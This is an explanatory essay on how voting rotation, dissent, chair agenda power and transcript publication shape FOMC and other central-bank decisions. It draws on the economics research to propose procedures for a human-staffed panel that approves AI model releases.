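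The transcripts of 365 meetings between 1976 and 2017 suggest how votes might affect decisions. Fos and Xu counted references to each district's places, companies, universities and newspapers. Governors mentioned a district 51 per cent more often when its president had a vote, and spoke more positively about voting districts. Every president attends and speaks every year, whether or not they vote, so access to information can't easily explain the difference.

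### How far rotation may have distorted rates

Fos and Xu then estimated that the Fed's rate would have been 36 basis points higher between 2000 and 2005 if inflation in all twelve districts had counted equally. They found that such gaps did not cancel out after two or three years, when the votes had moved to other districts, and could take decades to disappear.

This persistence comes partly from the method. The equation explains changes in the rate, so an estimated mistake at one meeting carries over almost in full to the next. A real committee that had set its rate too low might see inflation rising and correct the mistake, but Fos and Xu acknowledge that their calculation does not allow for the effect of interest rates on inflation. The 36 basis points are therefore a rough indication that the choice of voters can matter, but not a good estimate of the size of the effect.

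Fos and Xu also narrowed their main claim over time. In December 2023, they summarised the result as if it held for the FOMC in general (Fos and Xu, 2023). In the July 2024 version, which has the figures above, they limited it to periods when inflation varied widely between districts. A later version, *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?*, finds that inflation in the voting districts influenced the federal funds rate in only 130 of the 472 meetings. In these meetings the rate was a relevant tool, inflation varied widely between districts and the decision was unanimous.

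The last condition is a concern because unanimity is known only after the vote and may depend on who is voting. Choosing meetings by their result can exaggerate a pattern. National inflation had no significant effect in the 130 meetings either. The more likely explanation is that regional and national inflation move together too closely for the data to separate them well. A less likely one is that a committee responsible for the whole country followed prices in five districts and ignored the national figure.

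However, Fos and Xu (2025) report that the pattern also appears with unemployment and remains when they control for national conditions and the Fed staff's forecasts. Rotation probably shifts some decisions towards the voting members' districts, but perhaps in no more than about a quarter of meetings.

### How votes matter when everyone agrees

Formal dissent is rare at the FOMC. According to Gigafact (2026), members cast nine dissenting votes out of 95 in 2025, two in 2024 and none in 2023. The choice of voters could still affect a unanimous decision, because the bargaining happens before the vote.

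Suppose each voter accepts any interest rate within 25 basis points of the one they prefer, and the chair wants a unanimous vote. If the voters' preferred rates range from 4 to 4.5 per cent, only 4.25 per cent is acceptable to all of them. If rotation then replaces everyone who prefers less than 4.25 per cent with people who want exactly that, the chair can get a unanimous vote for any rate from 4.25 to 4.5 per cent. The voting record shows no dissent in either case, but the rate chosen may differ.

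*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras et al., 2026) finds that dissenters have much less influence at later meetings. A voter who dislikes a proposal therefore has a reason to accept a small concession rather than dissent. A president without a vote can object just as strongly, but cannot offer to withhold a dissent in exchange for a concession.

The groups can also have different majorities. In spring 2026, the FOMC was debating whether to stop hinting that its next move would be a rate cut. MNI (2026), a financial news service, thought most of the 19 participants might favour the change by June. But it was unclear whether most of the 12 voters, who were more dovish, would favour it too.

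Who votes should not matter if members have similar aims and discuss their information honestly. Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2022), in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions*, cite a theoretical result by Coughlan that when preferences are close enough, members can share what they know and then all vote the same way. Members of an AI body who agree on how much risk to accept could probably rotate votes without much harm. If they disagree about that, the wording of their reports might change with the voters, so unanimous reports would not show that rotation had no effect.

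### How members behave without a vote

Rotation could also change how members act. Ehrmann and colleagues tested two opposing hypotheses about regional presidents. According to the loss-compensation hypothesis, presidents without a vote try harder to persuade others through speeches and discussion. The motivation hypothesis is that they try less hard, because their effort is less likely to succeed when they can't also vote.

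They used transcripts of 160 FOMC meetings from 1994 to 2013 and about 2,800 speeches by Fed officials, of which 875 concerned monetary policy. They measured how closely the number and tone of each president's speeches followed the gap between unemployment in the president's district and national unemployment. They measured tone by the share of negative words, after adjusting the word list for central banking, where "declining unemployment" is good news even though "declining" usually counts as negative.

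The results supported the motivation hypothesis. When the gap between district and national unemployment widened by one percentage point, the chance that a president gave a speech before the next meeting rose by 8.6 percentage points in voting years. In other years the estimated rise was 6.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The tone of speeches responded more than twice as strongly to local unemployment in voting years as in other years.

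A similar difference appeared in presidents' first remarks at a meeting, but not when Ehrmann and colleagues combined all their remarks at that meeting. Having a vote had no clear effect on the length of their remarks. Overall, presidents gave at least one speech in about a third of the periods between meetings, whether or not they had a vote. The vote seems to have changed what prompted them to speak and their tone more than how much they spoke.

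The difference was larger after meetings with dissents. Presidents with a vote reacted more strongly to conditions in their districts after these meetings, while those without one did not. This fits the idea that a vote matters more when the committee is divided.

The study's measure does not clearly show motivation, because a president who talks more about local unemployment may have prepared more thoroughly or may be pressing harder for the district. If members of an AI body behaved similarly, a biologist without a vote might still attend but argue less forcefully about a biological danger. The body would then lose some of the benefit of letting everyone speak.

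### Why markets react less to voters

Ehrmann and colleagues report in their summary for VoxEU that yields on US government debt moved less after speeches by presidents in their voting years, although one might expect traders to pay more attention to presidents who are about to vote. The difference equalled 26 per cent of the average daily change for three-month debt and 11 per cent for five-year debt.

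They suggest that traders care mainly about the national economy and learn less from speeches that dwell on one district. In support of this, the difference for three-month debt was larger in the periods when presidents' speeches followed local conditions most closely. It was 35 per cent before the Fed published its regular report on regional conditions and 40 per cent after meetings with dissents.

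This explanation is hard to reconcile with Fos and Xu's finding that the prices of futures, which traders use to bet on the Fed's rate, reflect inflation in the voting districts before the committee meets. Their finding suggests that traders do care about those districts. Both findings could be right if traders already know the local figures by the time a president speaks, so that the speech adds little. Traders may also already know more about the views of presidents who are voting that year.

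### Drawing nine voters from fifteen

Suppose an AI body has 15 members, and a company submits a model that six of them would hold back and nine would release. If everyone votes, the strict members lose by nine votes to six. But if a random draw chooses nine members to vote, and the majority decides, the strict members win whenever the draw includes at least five of them:

P = [C(6, 5) · C(9, 4) + C(6, 6) · C(9, 3)] / C(15, 9) = (756 + 84) / 5,005 ≈ 17%.

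About one borderline model in six would therefore get a different decision purely because of the draw. If the body considered ten such models in a year and drew new voters each time, it would have an 84 per cent chance of holding back at least one. Companies with equally risky models could get opposite decisions a few weeks apart.

Drawing voters within groups, as central banks rotate votes within theirs, may not solve the problem. If the 15 members form three groups of five, perhaps by region or field, and the draw picks three voters from each, the outcome depends on how the six strict members are spread across the groups.

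| Strict members in each group | Chance that they have a majority of the nine votes |
|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 2 | 19% |
| 3, 3 and 0 | 13% |
| 4, 2 and 0 | 12% |
| 5, 1 and 0 | 0% |

If members' views are unrelated to their group, the strict members may be spread evenly across the groups, in which case grouping makes a strict majority slightly more likely. This is because in a single draw from all 15 members, each strict member chosen leaves fewer strict members for every remaining place, but with separate draws, the number chosen from one group doesn't affect the number chosen from the next.

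Grouping helps when it separates people with different views. In the last row, one group can supply at most three strict voters and another at most one, so strict members never have the five votes they need. The most exact method would be to rotate four votes among the six strict members and five among the other nine. Strict members would then always have 44 per cent of the votes, close to their 40 per cent of the seats.

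But someone would have to decide who counts as strict, which is also the problem with reserving seats by opinion. The founders could instead group members by professional background, which outsiders can check, and later compare how the groups voted. If the groups had voted alike, the grouping would do little to keep the balance steady.

### Companies that wait for better voters

A company that needs a decision on a model usually chooses when to submit it. If the company knows who will be voting and what they think, it can wait for a more favourable group. Interest-rate committees don't face this problem, because they set their own meeting dates and nobody submits a rate to them for approval.

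In the example of nine voters drawn from 15, a company that takes whichever voters it gets has a 17 per cent chance of facing a strict majority. If it can see two independent draws in advance and choose between them, it faces a strict majority only when both draws produce one, which happens less than 3 per cent of the time. With three draws to choose from, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

Frequent rotation on a published calendar makes this easier. Under a monthly scheme like the ECB's, a company might have to delay a release by only a few weeks. Under yearly rotation, the wait would usually be much longer, though a company that finished a model in November could easily hold it until January. Competition would push some companies to submit at once, but those with the most worrying test results would have the most to gain from waiting.

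The best safeguard is to draw the voters only after the company has submitted all the required evidence, using a method that outsiders can check. If the company withdraws the model and resubmits it, even slightly altered and under a new name, the same members should vote on it. Otherwise the company could keep resubmitting until it got a favourable draw.

A late draw would also stop officials inside the body from delaying a case until they liked the voters. If the results from the Fed also apply here, it might keep members more engaged, since each of the 15 would have a 60 per cent chance of voting on any new case. The members drawn would need enough time afterwards to study the evidence in detail.

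### When rotation is worth its cost

Leaving competent people out of a vote usually makes the result less accurate. In the earlier example, where members judge independently and are each right seven times in ten, going from nine voters to 15 would halve the share of missed dangers, from 10 to 5 per cent. The extra votes would help less if members relied on the same evidence, but rotation would still need some benefit to offset the lost accuracy.

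Rotating votes could reduce members' work. If nine of 15 part-time members study each case in depth, each member has 40 per cent fewer cases to prepare. Rotation could also improve the balance between different kinds of members, as with the governors and regional presidents at the Fed. A body that needs neither has little reason to rotate votes.

| Arrangement | Chance that the six strict members decide | Main drawback |
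|---|---|---|
| All 15 vote | None | Everyone has to study every case |
| Nine drawn for each case | 17% for each case | Similar models can get different decisions |
| Nine drawn for each year | 17% for each year | One draw tilts a whole year, and companies may wait for the next |
| Nine permanent voters among the 15 | All or none, depending on who they are | The other six may lose interest |
| A body of only nine | All or none, depending on who they are | It loses the knowledge of six people |

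Whether to draw voters for each case or for each year is partly a question of fairness. Voters who serve for a year can apply the same standard to competing models and learn from earlier cases, but an unusual draw affects every decision that year. For a body that decides on only a few models a year, it seems better to draw voters for each case and publish the reasons for each decision, so that later voters can follow earlier decisions and explain any departure from them.

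Proposals to reform the FOMC raise similar issues. Fos and Xu note that giving every president a vote could weaken the governors, whom the presidents would outnumber by twelve to seven. If only the governors voted, the presidents might lose interest in the committee. On VoxEU, Ehrmann and colleagues suggest that presidents without any votes might instead look for other ways to influence policy. Their study found no such effort by presidents in their nonvoting years. But those presidents would get their vote back within a year or two, so the study doesn't show how presidents would respond to losing it permanently.

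Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, avoided rotation in another way before the euro. According to CIDOB, four of the country's 16 states each had a regional central bank president on the bank's governing body, and the other twelve shared five presidents. An international AI body could let groups of small countries each choose one permanent member. The same members would then vote on every case, but the countries in each group would have to agree on whom to appoint.

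A body of 15 may do best to rotate voting rights only for some decisions. Nine members drawn by lot could request more tests or impose a short delay, because a mistake there does limited harm. All 15 could vote on whether a company may publish a model's weights, because no later vote could undo publication.

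## The chair and dissenting votes

Voting members who disagree with a decision do not always vote against it, so a count of dissents understates disagreement. Transcripts of FOMC meetings show by how much. They also suggest that the chair affects both the decision and how many members dissent.

### Disagreement behind the votes

Howes and colleagues coded the transcripts of 268 FOMC meetings from 1966 to 1990, when participants did not expect outsiders to read them. At least two research assistants went through each transcript, usually 80 to 100 pages long, and a third dealt with any discrepancies. The researchers then made the final classifications themselves.

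The researchers recorded which interest rate each participant wanted and why. Fed staff usually gave the committee three policy options, A, B and C, so the researchers could convert a preference for one of them into a number. They could assign a number in 3,008 of 4,772 cases, counting each participant at each meeting as one case.

*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that participants at many Fed meetings proposed two, three or more different decisions. On average, 18 per cent of participants wanted a rate at least 25 basis points away from the one the committee chose, and about 10 per cent wanted one at least 50 basis points away. The shares were very similar among voters, yet voters dissented only 8 per cent of the time. The 18 per cent understates disagreement because it leaves out anyone who came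 to agree with the committee's choice during the meeting.

Participants at the same meeting all received the same staff forecasts, so the forecasts could not explain why they wanted different interest rates. Their beliefs about how rates work explained more. Doves tended to think that a rate change would mainly affect output, and hawks that it would mainly affect prices. Members of an AI body could likewise accept the same test results but disagree about how much a model's ability would help an attacker. A vote count would not show the reason for their disagreement.

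Meade (2002), in *Central Bank Decisions*, compared what FOMC members said with how they voted at 40 meetings between 1992 and 1996, when Alan Greenspan was chair. The committee decided on an interest rate and a "bias", a hint about the likely direction of its next move.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Voters who dissented | 6.7% |
| Voters who disagreed with Greenspan's proposed rate in discussion | 10.5% |
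| All participants who disagreed with the proposed rate in discussion | 14% |
| Voters who did not express agreement with both the rate and the bias | 30% |

Meade thinks the last figure probably overstates disagreement. Counting only voters who objected to the rate or the bias gives about 23 per cent, still more than three times the share who dissented. The bias may have reduced the number of dissents. Thornton and Wheelock, whom Meade cites, concluded that potential dissenters voted with the majority on the current rate in exchange for a bias that hinted at future policy.

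### How closely decisions follow the chair

Howes and colleagues also estimated how much the committee's decision moved with each participant's preference. An estimate of 1 means that when a participant wanted a rate change one percentage point larger, the actual change was also one point larger.

| Role | One person's preference | Average preference of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.82 | 0.82 |
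| Governors and the New York president | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Regional presidents with a vote | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Regional presidents without a vote | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The chair's figure is not very precise, with a standard error of about 0.2. The other groups come closer to the chair when their members' preferences are averaged, probably because individual quirks cancel out. Presidents with a vote had only slightly more influence than those without one, and the difference could be due to chance. This fits Fos and Xu's later finding that voting rights affect decisions only at some meetings.

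Persuasive members gained a little influence. A voter's influence figure rose by about 0.02 for each approving mention by another participant, net of critical mentions. The most-cited members other than the chair received about two such mentions per meeting, far too few to close the gap with the chair.

However, these figures are correlations. A chair who knows which position the majority will take can present it as a personal preference. The chair's figure would then be high even if the chair had little power.

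### Whether chairs lead or follow the majority

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, tested four models of how a committee turns its members' preferences into a decision. Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent, the median member wants 4.5 and the chair wants 5.25. Each member dislikes a rate above their preferred one as much as a rate equally far below it.

| Model | How the committee decides | New rate |
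|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The median member's preference wins | 4.5% |
| Dictator | The chair decides alone | 5.25% |
| Chair controls the agenda | Members accept the chair's proposal or keep the old rate | 5% |
| Consensus | Any change needs a supermajority | Perhaps 4.25% |

A chair who controls the agenda can get 5 per cent because it is at least as close to the median member's preferred rate as the existing 4 per cent. In general, if the old rate is *q* and the median member wants a higher rate *m*, the chair can raise the rate as far as 2*m* − *q*. Under the consensus model, the chair also needs the votes of more hesitant members. If one of them wants only 4.25 per cent, the committee may not go above that.

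Riboni and Ruge-Murcia compared the models with interest-rate decisions at the Federal Reserve, the ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and Sweden's Riksbank. The consensus model fitted best at all five, even though their formal procedures differ. The Bank of England, for example, decides by majority vote. Unwritten rules may therefore affect a committee's decisions as much as its formal procedures do.

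*The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020), a later study of the Fed alone, uses a model in which the median member can, with some probability, make a counter-proposal if the committee rejects the chair's proposal. If that probability is zero, the chair controls the agenda completely. As it approaches one, the decision moves towards what the median member wants. A version with a probability between zero and one fit data from 1974 to 2008 better than the dictator model did, both for the whole period and for each of the five chairs.

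They conclude that the chair's proposals pass because the chair designs them to pass. *The Role of the Chairman* gives a reason for doing this, which is that losing a vote could damage the credibility of both the chair and the committee.

Howes and colleagues rely on what chairs said they wanted, but Riboni and Ruge-Murcia think chairs had already taken account of what their colleagues would accept when they said it. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia avoid this problem by inferring preferences from a model. However, the model assumes that hawks and doves stay the same distance apart over time, and some FOMC members changed sides. Chairs would provide better evidence if they wrote down their preferred decision before consulting anyone, and an AI body could require this from its first case.

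### What dissent may cost

Strong disagreement rarely leads to dissent. Howes and colleagues found that a voter whose preferred rate was one percentage point further from the average was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent. The identity of the chair mattered as much or more. Members were about 5 points more likely to dissent under Paul Volcker and Greenspan, and almost 12 points more likely under William Miller, than under William McChesney Martin, who chaired the committee until 1970.

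Members may hold back because dissenting reduces their influence. On the same scale as before, the average participant who had not recently dissented had an influence of 0.42. Each dissent in the previous four meetings lowered this by 0.08, or about a fifth. Having dissented at least once lowered it by about a third.

The evidence for this loss is only suggestive. With the fullest set of controls, the effect of having dissented at least once is no longer statistically significant. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Colleagues may punish dissenters by listening to them less, or members may dissent once they realise the committee is already moving away from them. Howes and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but favour punishment.

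The order of voting may also limit dissent. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that there were only two "dissent seats", which members filled as they voted in alphabetical order. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia note that a later study found statistical support for this. If so, a member near the end of the alphabet might vote with the majority because two others had already dissented. An AI body can avoid this by having everyone vote at once.

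### FOMC dissents in 2025 and 2026

Dissents became more common toward the end of Jerome Powell's time as chair and continued under Kevin Warsh. The table covers selected meetings.

| Meeting | Chair | Dissents | What the dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Powell | 2 | A rate cut |
| October 2025 | Powell | 2 | One wanted a larger cut, the other no cut |
| December 2025 | Powell | 3 | One wanted a larger cut, the others no cut |
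| April 2026 | Powell | 4 | One wanted a cut, the others no hint of further cuts |
| July 2026 | Warsh | 3 | A rate rise |
| September 2026 | Warsh | 0 | – |
| October 2026 | Warsh | 2 | A rate rise |

The two dissenters in July 2025 were both governors, which had not happened since December 1993, Derby reported for Reuters. Three members dissented in December, but in opposite directions. De Chazal's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026* reports that Stephen Miran wanted a larger cut, while Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none.

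The record of dissenting votes also leaves out people who had no vote. According to MNI's *Fed Minutes Preview* (2025), six of the 19 participants submitted year-end projections that implied no cut in December, but only two voters dissented for that reason. Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) explained that several regional presidents without a vote were among the opponents.

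The four dissents at Powell's last meeting as chair were the most since October 1992, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). Three of the four dissenters objected to the phrase "additional adjustments", which implied that more rate cuts would follow. But more dissents do not necessarily mean a more divided committee. *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* describes an index that uses the wording of the minutes to measure hidden dissent. The index was higher in November 2022, when nobody dissented, than in April 2026. Such an index is only a rough guide, since cautious wording may reflect uncertainty instead of disagreement.

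Howes and colleagues expect more dissents when a chair is about to leave, because the chair can no longer punish dissenters. The dissents in April 2026, when Powell was about to leave, fit that prediction, but Warsh faced three at his second meeting. Burns (2026) notes in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* that Powell faced none until his eleventh. Persistent inflation probably explains some of the dissents under both chairs.

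Seven weeks after the July dissents, the committee voted 12–0 for the higher rate the dissenters had wanted (Federal Reserve, 2026). Whether or not the dissents influenced that decision, they gave useful advance information about where policy might go. In October, Governor Lisa Cook and the Cleveland Fed president, Beth Hammack, dissented in favor of another rise. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a governor and a regional president had last dissented on the same side 34 years earlier.

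### Whether dissent is useful

Dissenters can reveal arguments that an agreed statement leaves out, which lets readers judge the reasoning as well as the vote. After the April meeting, Minneapolis Fed president Neel Kashkari published an essay arguing that the committee should signal that its next interest rate move could be either a cut or a rise (Bloomberg's *Three Fed Officials Say Rising Uncertainty Drove Dissents* (2026)).

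Dissent can also protect a committee from groupthink. In remarks collected in Wrightson ICAP's *Policy-making by Committee*, Thomas Hoenig, then president of the Kansas City Fed, warned in 2010 that policymakers who keep talking to the same people get bad outcomes. If Riboni and Ruge-Murcia are right, the possibility of opposition also moderates the chair's proposals, even when nobody dissents.

Dissent can make it less clear who is responsible for a decision. A member who votes against every difficult decision never has to defend one. A company could also quote two lenient dissenters to suggest that a decision to hold its model was unreasonable. *The Role of the Chairman* cites Janet Yellen, a former Fed governor who later chaired the Fed's rate-setting committee, on the importance of consensus for credibility.

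Members may also dissent to impress someone outside the committee. In December 2025, when the president was about to name Powell's successor, Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* reported that many on Wall Street expected the new chair to favour more interest rate cuts. At such a time, a governor's vote for a larger cut can look like an attempt to win the job, even if it is sincere. On an AI body, a member might want to impress a laboratory by being lenient or a campaign group by being strict.

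A ban on dissent would stop members from dissenting to get attention, but it would also remove the information that dissents provide. It would be better to require dissenters to state which decision they would have made, what evidence supports it and what would change their mind. The majority would then have to answer in writing. Members who wanted attention could still dissent, but they would have to make an argument that colleagues could test against later evidence.

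### Who speaks first

Under Greenspan, FOMC meetings had two rounds. In the first, the chair stayed silent while others discussed the economy. In the second, he opened the discussion of policy with a recommendation, and he voted first. At the Bank of England, as Meade described it in 2002, a deputy governor made the first proposal, the governor spoke last and everyone voted at the same time.

Bank of England members dissented in 16.6 per cent of their votes, compared with 7.8 per cent at the FOMC between 1970 and 2002. The order of speaking may explain part of the gap, but the Bank also holds each member individually accountable for meeting its inflation target, which gives members another reason to vote according to their own views.

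López-Moctezuma (2018), in *Sequential Deliberation in Collective Decision-Making*, used FOMC records from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how much members learn from earlier speakers. The estimates suggest that in 36 per cent of meetings, a typical member made a different recommendation than they would have made using only their own information. The best alternative speaking order, with more experienced members first, would have reduced mistakes by only 3 per cent, so changing the order may help little. However, the model assumes that members weigh what they hear correctly, without deferring to a colleague's status.

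Even perfectly rational members can mislead one another if they hear only conclusions. Suppose nine members must say whether a model is dangerous, and the two answers are equally likely at the start. Each has separate evidence that is right seven times in ten, and they announce their conclusions in turn. If the first two agree, the third has good reason to join them even if their own evidence points the other way, and so does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their views cancel out and the third speaker in effect starts again. The chance that the majority is wrong is

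0.09 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³) + 0.42⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 16%,

where 0.09 is the chance that two speakers in a row are both wrong and 0.42 is the chance that they disagree. If all nine write down their conclusions before hearing anyone else's, the majority is wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

An AI body could collect a written judgement and a short list of reasons from every member before the meeting. Members would read them all and discuss the differences, and could change their minds before voting. This would take each member perhaps an hour per case and keep the first speaker from setting the direction of the discussion.

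### Who chairs and who sets the agenda

A chair's power over an AI body would come mainly from choosing what members vote on and when. Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) covers Warsh's plan for strategy meetings with no policy decision, which shows how a chair can influence a committee's calendar. If a company may release a model unless the body objects, a chair who favours release can allow it simply by postponing the vote.

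Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011) use a theoretical model in *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* to show that how much agenda power a chair should have depends on how overconfident the members are. They also find that staff produce better advice in a flat organisation than in a hierarchical one. The staff who summarise test results for an AI body should therefore answer questions from every member, instead of reporting only to the chair.

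A rotating chair would prevent one person from controlling the agenda for years, but frequent rotation would let companies wait for a lenient chair. Members could instead elect a chair for two or three years, though a majority would probably choose one of its own. The chair could then run the meetings while another member drafted the proposal for each case, two jobs that the Fed chair combines. The drafter would be chosen by lot after the company submits its evidence.

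The minority would still need a way to raise a question that the chair and the drafter preferred to avoid. The EU panel's rule on requesting hearings would not be enough, because the chair can refuse to forward a request. A stronger rule for a council of nine would let any three members add a question or an option to the agenda and guarantee a vote on it within a week. To discourage delaying tactics, the council could limit each member to a few such requests a year.

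### One release decision under two procedures

Suppose a company asks a council of nine to approve a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The council could allow the release now, allow it only to screened customers, or hold the model for three months. The members' preferences are as follows.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Release now | Limits | Hold |
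| 2 | Limits | Release now | Hold |
| 1 | Limits | Hold | Release now |
| 3 | Hold | Limits | Release now |

Under the first procedure, only the chair can make a proposal, and the model stays on hold unless the council approves it. The chair wants to release the model now and proposes doing so. The two members who would rather have limits still prefer release to a hold, so they vote in favour, and the proposal passes by five votes to four. If two of the four opponents decide that dissent is not worthwhile and vote in favour too, the recorded vote is seven to two.

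Under the second procedure, the nine members have the same preferences, but all of them submit their views in writing, any three can add an option, and the council compares the options in pairs. The three members who rank limits first add that option. It beats both immediate release and a hold by six votes to three, so the company may release the model only to screened customers.

Under the first procedure, the result also depends on who chairs the council and what happens if no proposal passes.

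| Chair's first choice | Only the chair proposes, hold by default | Only the chair proposes, release by default | Any three members can add an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Release now | Release now | Limits |
| Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Hold | Hold | Limits | Limits |

When a hold is the default, every chair gets their first choice, and a chair who wants a hold gets it by proposing nothing. When release is the default, a chair who wants a hold would lose a vote on it by five to four and has to settle for limits.

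The right to add an option can affect the outcome even if nobody uses it. If the two members who prefer limits know they can propose them after rejecting immediate release, they have no reason to accept the chair's first proposal. A chair who expects this would do better to propose limits from the start.

Comparing options in pairs does not always produce a winner. If members had other preferences, release could beat limits, limits could beat a hold, and a hold could beat release. Whoever chose the order of the votes could then decide the result, so the council's rules would have to settle such cases in advance, perhaps by keeping the model on hold for two weeks and then voting again.

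## Publishing votes and debates, and how predictable decisions become

The transcripts that show how much FOMC members disagreed survive because Fed staff kept typed copies of meeting recordings. From the mid-1970s, staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, typed up each tape and later recorded over it. Most members didn't know that staff kept the typed copies. Alan Greenspan told them in October 1993, while a congressional committee was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and by early 1995 it had formally extended this to new ones.

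Members had believed their debates were private until that autumn, when they began to expect that outsiders would eventually read every word. Greenspan had told Congress that he feared publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The change surprised most members, which lets economists test whether he was right.

### Why an audience might help or hurt

Publication may lead members to prepare better, because outsiders can see who has done the work. Economists call this the discipline effect. In a model by Bengt Holmström, the reward for effort depends on how far one performance can change outsiders' opinion of a person. In simplified form, the weight they give to a new performance is

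weight = c / (k + c),

where *c* is how clearly they can see it and *k* is how much they already know about the person. Suppose publication raises *c* from 1 to 3. For a newcomer with *k* = 1, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.75. For a veteran with *k* = 9, it rises only from 0.10 to 0.25, so the newcomer gains more from preparing well.

The conformity effect works against this. Competent people who look at the same economy tend to agree, so a member who stands alone can look incompetent. Members who are unsure of their ability have a reason to stay close to the group when others are watching, while confident members may exaggerate their differences. Newcomers are more likely to be unsure, so they will probably conform more.

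### How members changed after 1993

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the transcripts. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats each statement as a mixture of topics, so that the probability of finding word *v* in statement *d* is

p(d, v) = Σ θ(d, k) · β(k, v), summed over 40 topics *k*,

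where θ(d, k) is the topic's share of the statement and β(k, v) is the probability of the word within the topic. The researchers applied the model to 26,645 statements from the two rounds of discussion, on the economy and on interest rates. They then used Meade's record of who had disagreed with Greenspan to pick out the topics that best predicted disagreement.

In the discussion of interest rates, the average member used 45 per cent more numbers and 30 per cent more words after the change, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members seem to have read out longer prepared remarks and argued less. But the Fed also began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and economic conditions changed too.

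To deal with such problems, Hansen and colleagues compared less experienced members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. They studied the 19 people who were serving when the news broke, from 1989 to 1997, and estimated

behaviour = member effect + meeting effect + η × experience + φ × experience after the change + error,

where experience is the number of years a person had worked in the Federal Reserve System. Here the meeting effect accounts for changes in the economy and in the editing policy. φ shows whether experience made a different difference once members expected publication.

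The table compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. It shows how much more the newcomer's behaviour changed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
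| Concentration on a few policy topics | No clear difference | +9% |
| Estimated probability of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Members prepare for the first discussion in advance. Newcomers also used it to cover topics that their colleagues neglected, which suggests that they had gathered more information. In the second discussion, they had to react to Greenspan's proposal, and they said less and made safer comments. This pattern fits discipline in the first discussion and conformity in the second.

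The first figure in the table is weak evidence of better preparation. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a fictitious change in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy also appeared to rise by about 48 per cent, although that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The 78 per cent rise is more credible because the same test showed a fall in that measure. The method also cannot detect any effect of publication that was the same for newcomers and veterans.

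### Whether newcomers became more influential

If newcomers brought more information but were less willing to disagree, their contributions could have become either more or less useful. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring members' influence. A member scores highly if other members later talk about the same policy topics, and higher still if those members are influential. Google's original method for ranking web pages used the same principle.

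Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993. Their influence from one meeting to the next rose by 0.8 to 5.5 per cent for the whole committee, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between topics. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, but they don't claim that publication improved monetary policy.

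That caution is right because the score measures only whose topics spread. A newcomer who drew colleagues' attention to a false alarm would gain as much influence as one who spotted a real danger.

### Less disagreement and more accurate advice

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already used the events of 1993 to study disagreement. They compared 72 meetings before and after the change and found that members became less likely to disagree with Greenspan's proposals in discussion, which they interpreted as conformity.

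Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's original measure. Their own measure, estimated from members' choice of topics, showed a significant difference with 40 topics but not with 70. The fall in disagreement is therefore better established than the idea that newcomers' worries about their careers caused it.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) confirmed the fall over a longer period, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After 1993, the share of governors who wanted a rate at least 25 basis points away from the chair's proposal fell by about ten percentage points, from 29 per cent. Among regional presidents, it fell by about four points.

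Less disagreement could still mean better advice if members had been holding back their biases rather than their knowledge. To test this, Iaryczower and colleagues built a model in which each member has some private information, leans towards higher or lower interest rates, and wants outsiders to see them as an expert. They estimated that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms. Hawks and doves moved closer together because each side toned down its leaning to look competent and unbiased.

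The researchers infer which recommendation was right from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, because they never observe it directly. If members copied one another in ways the model doesn't capture, the members could look more accurate than they were. The overall result also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone founding an AI oversight body who considers one kind worse would need to know which kind publication reduces, and nobody has measured that for such a body.

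Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that better preparation matters much at the Fed, where members have large staffs to prepare for them. Part-time members of an AI panel usually lack such staffs, so the discipline effect might be larger there. The conformity effect might also be larger if members hope to work for an AI laboratory one day.

Publication also changed how regional presidents responded to unemployment in their districts. Once members expected publication, a typical president's estimated chance of disagreeing with the chair fell from 29 per cent to zero as the district's unemployment rate went from three points below the national rate to just over three points above it. The researchers found no clear link for the period before 1993.

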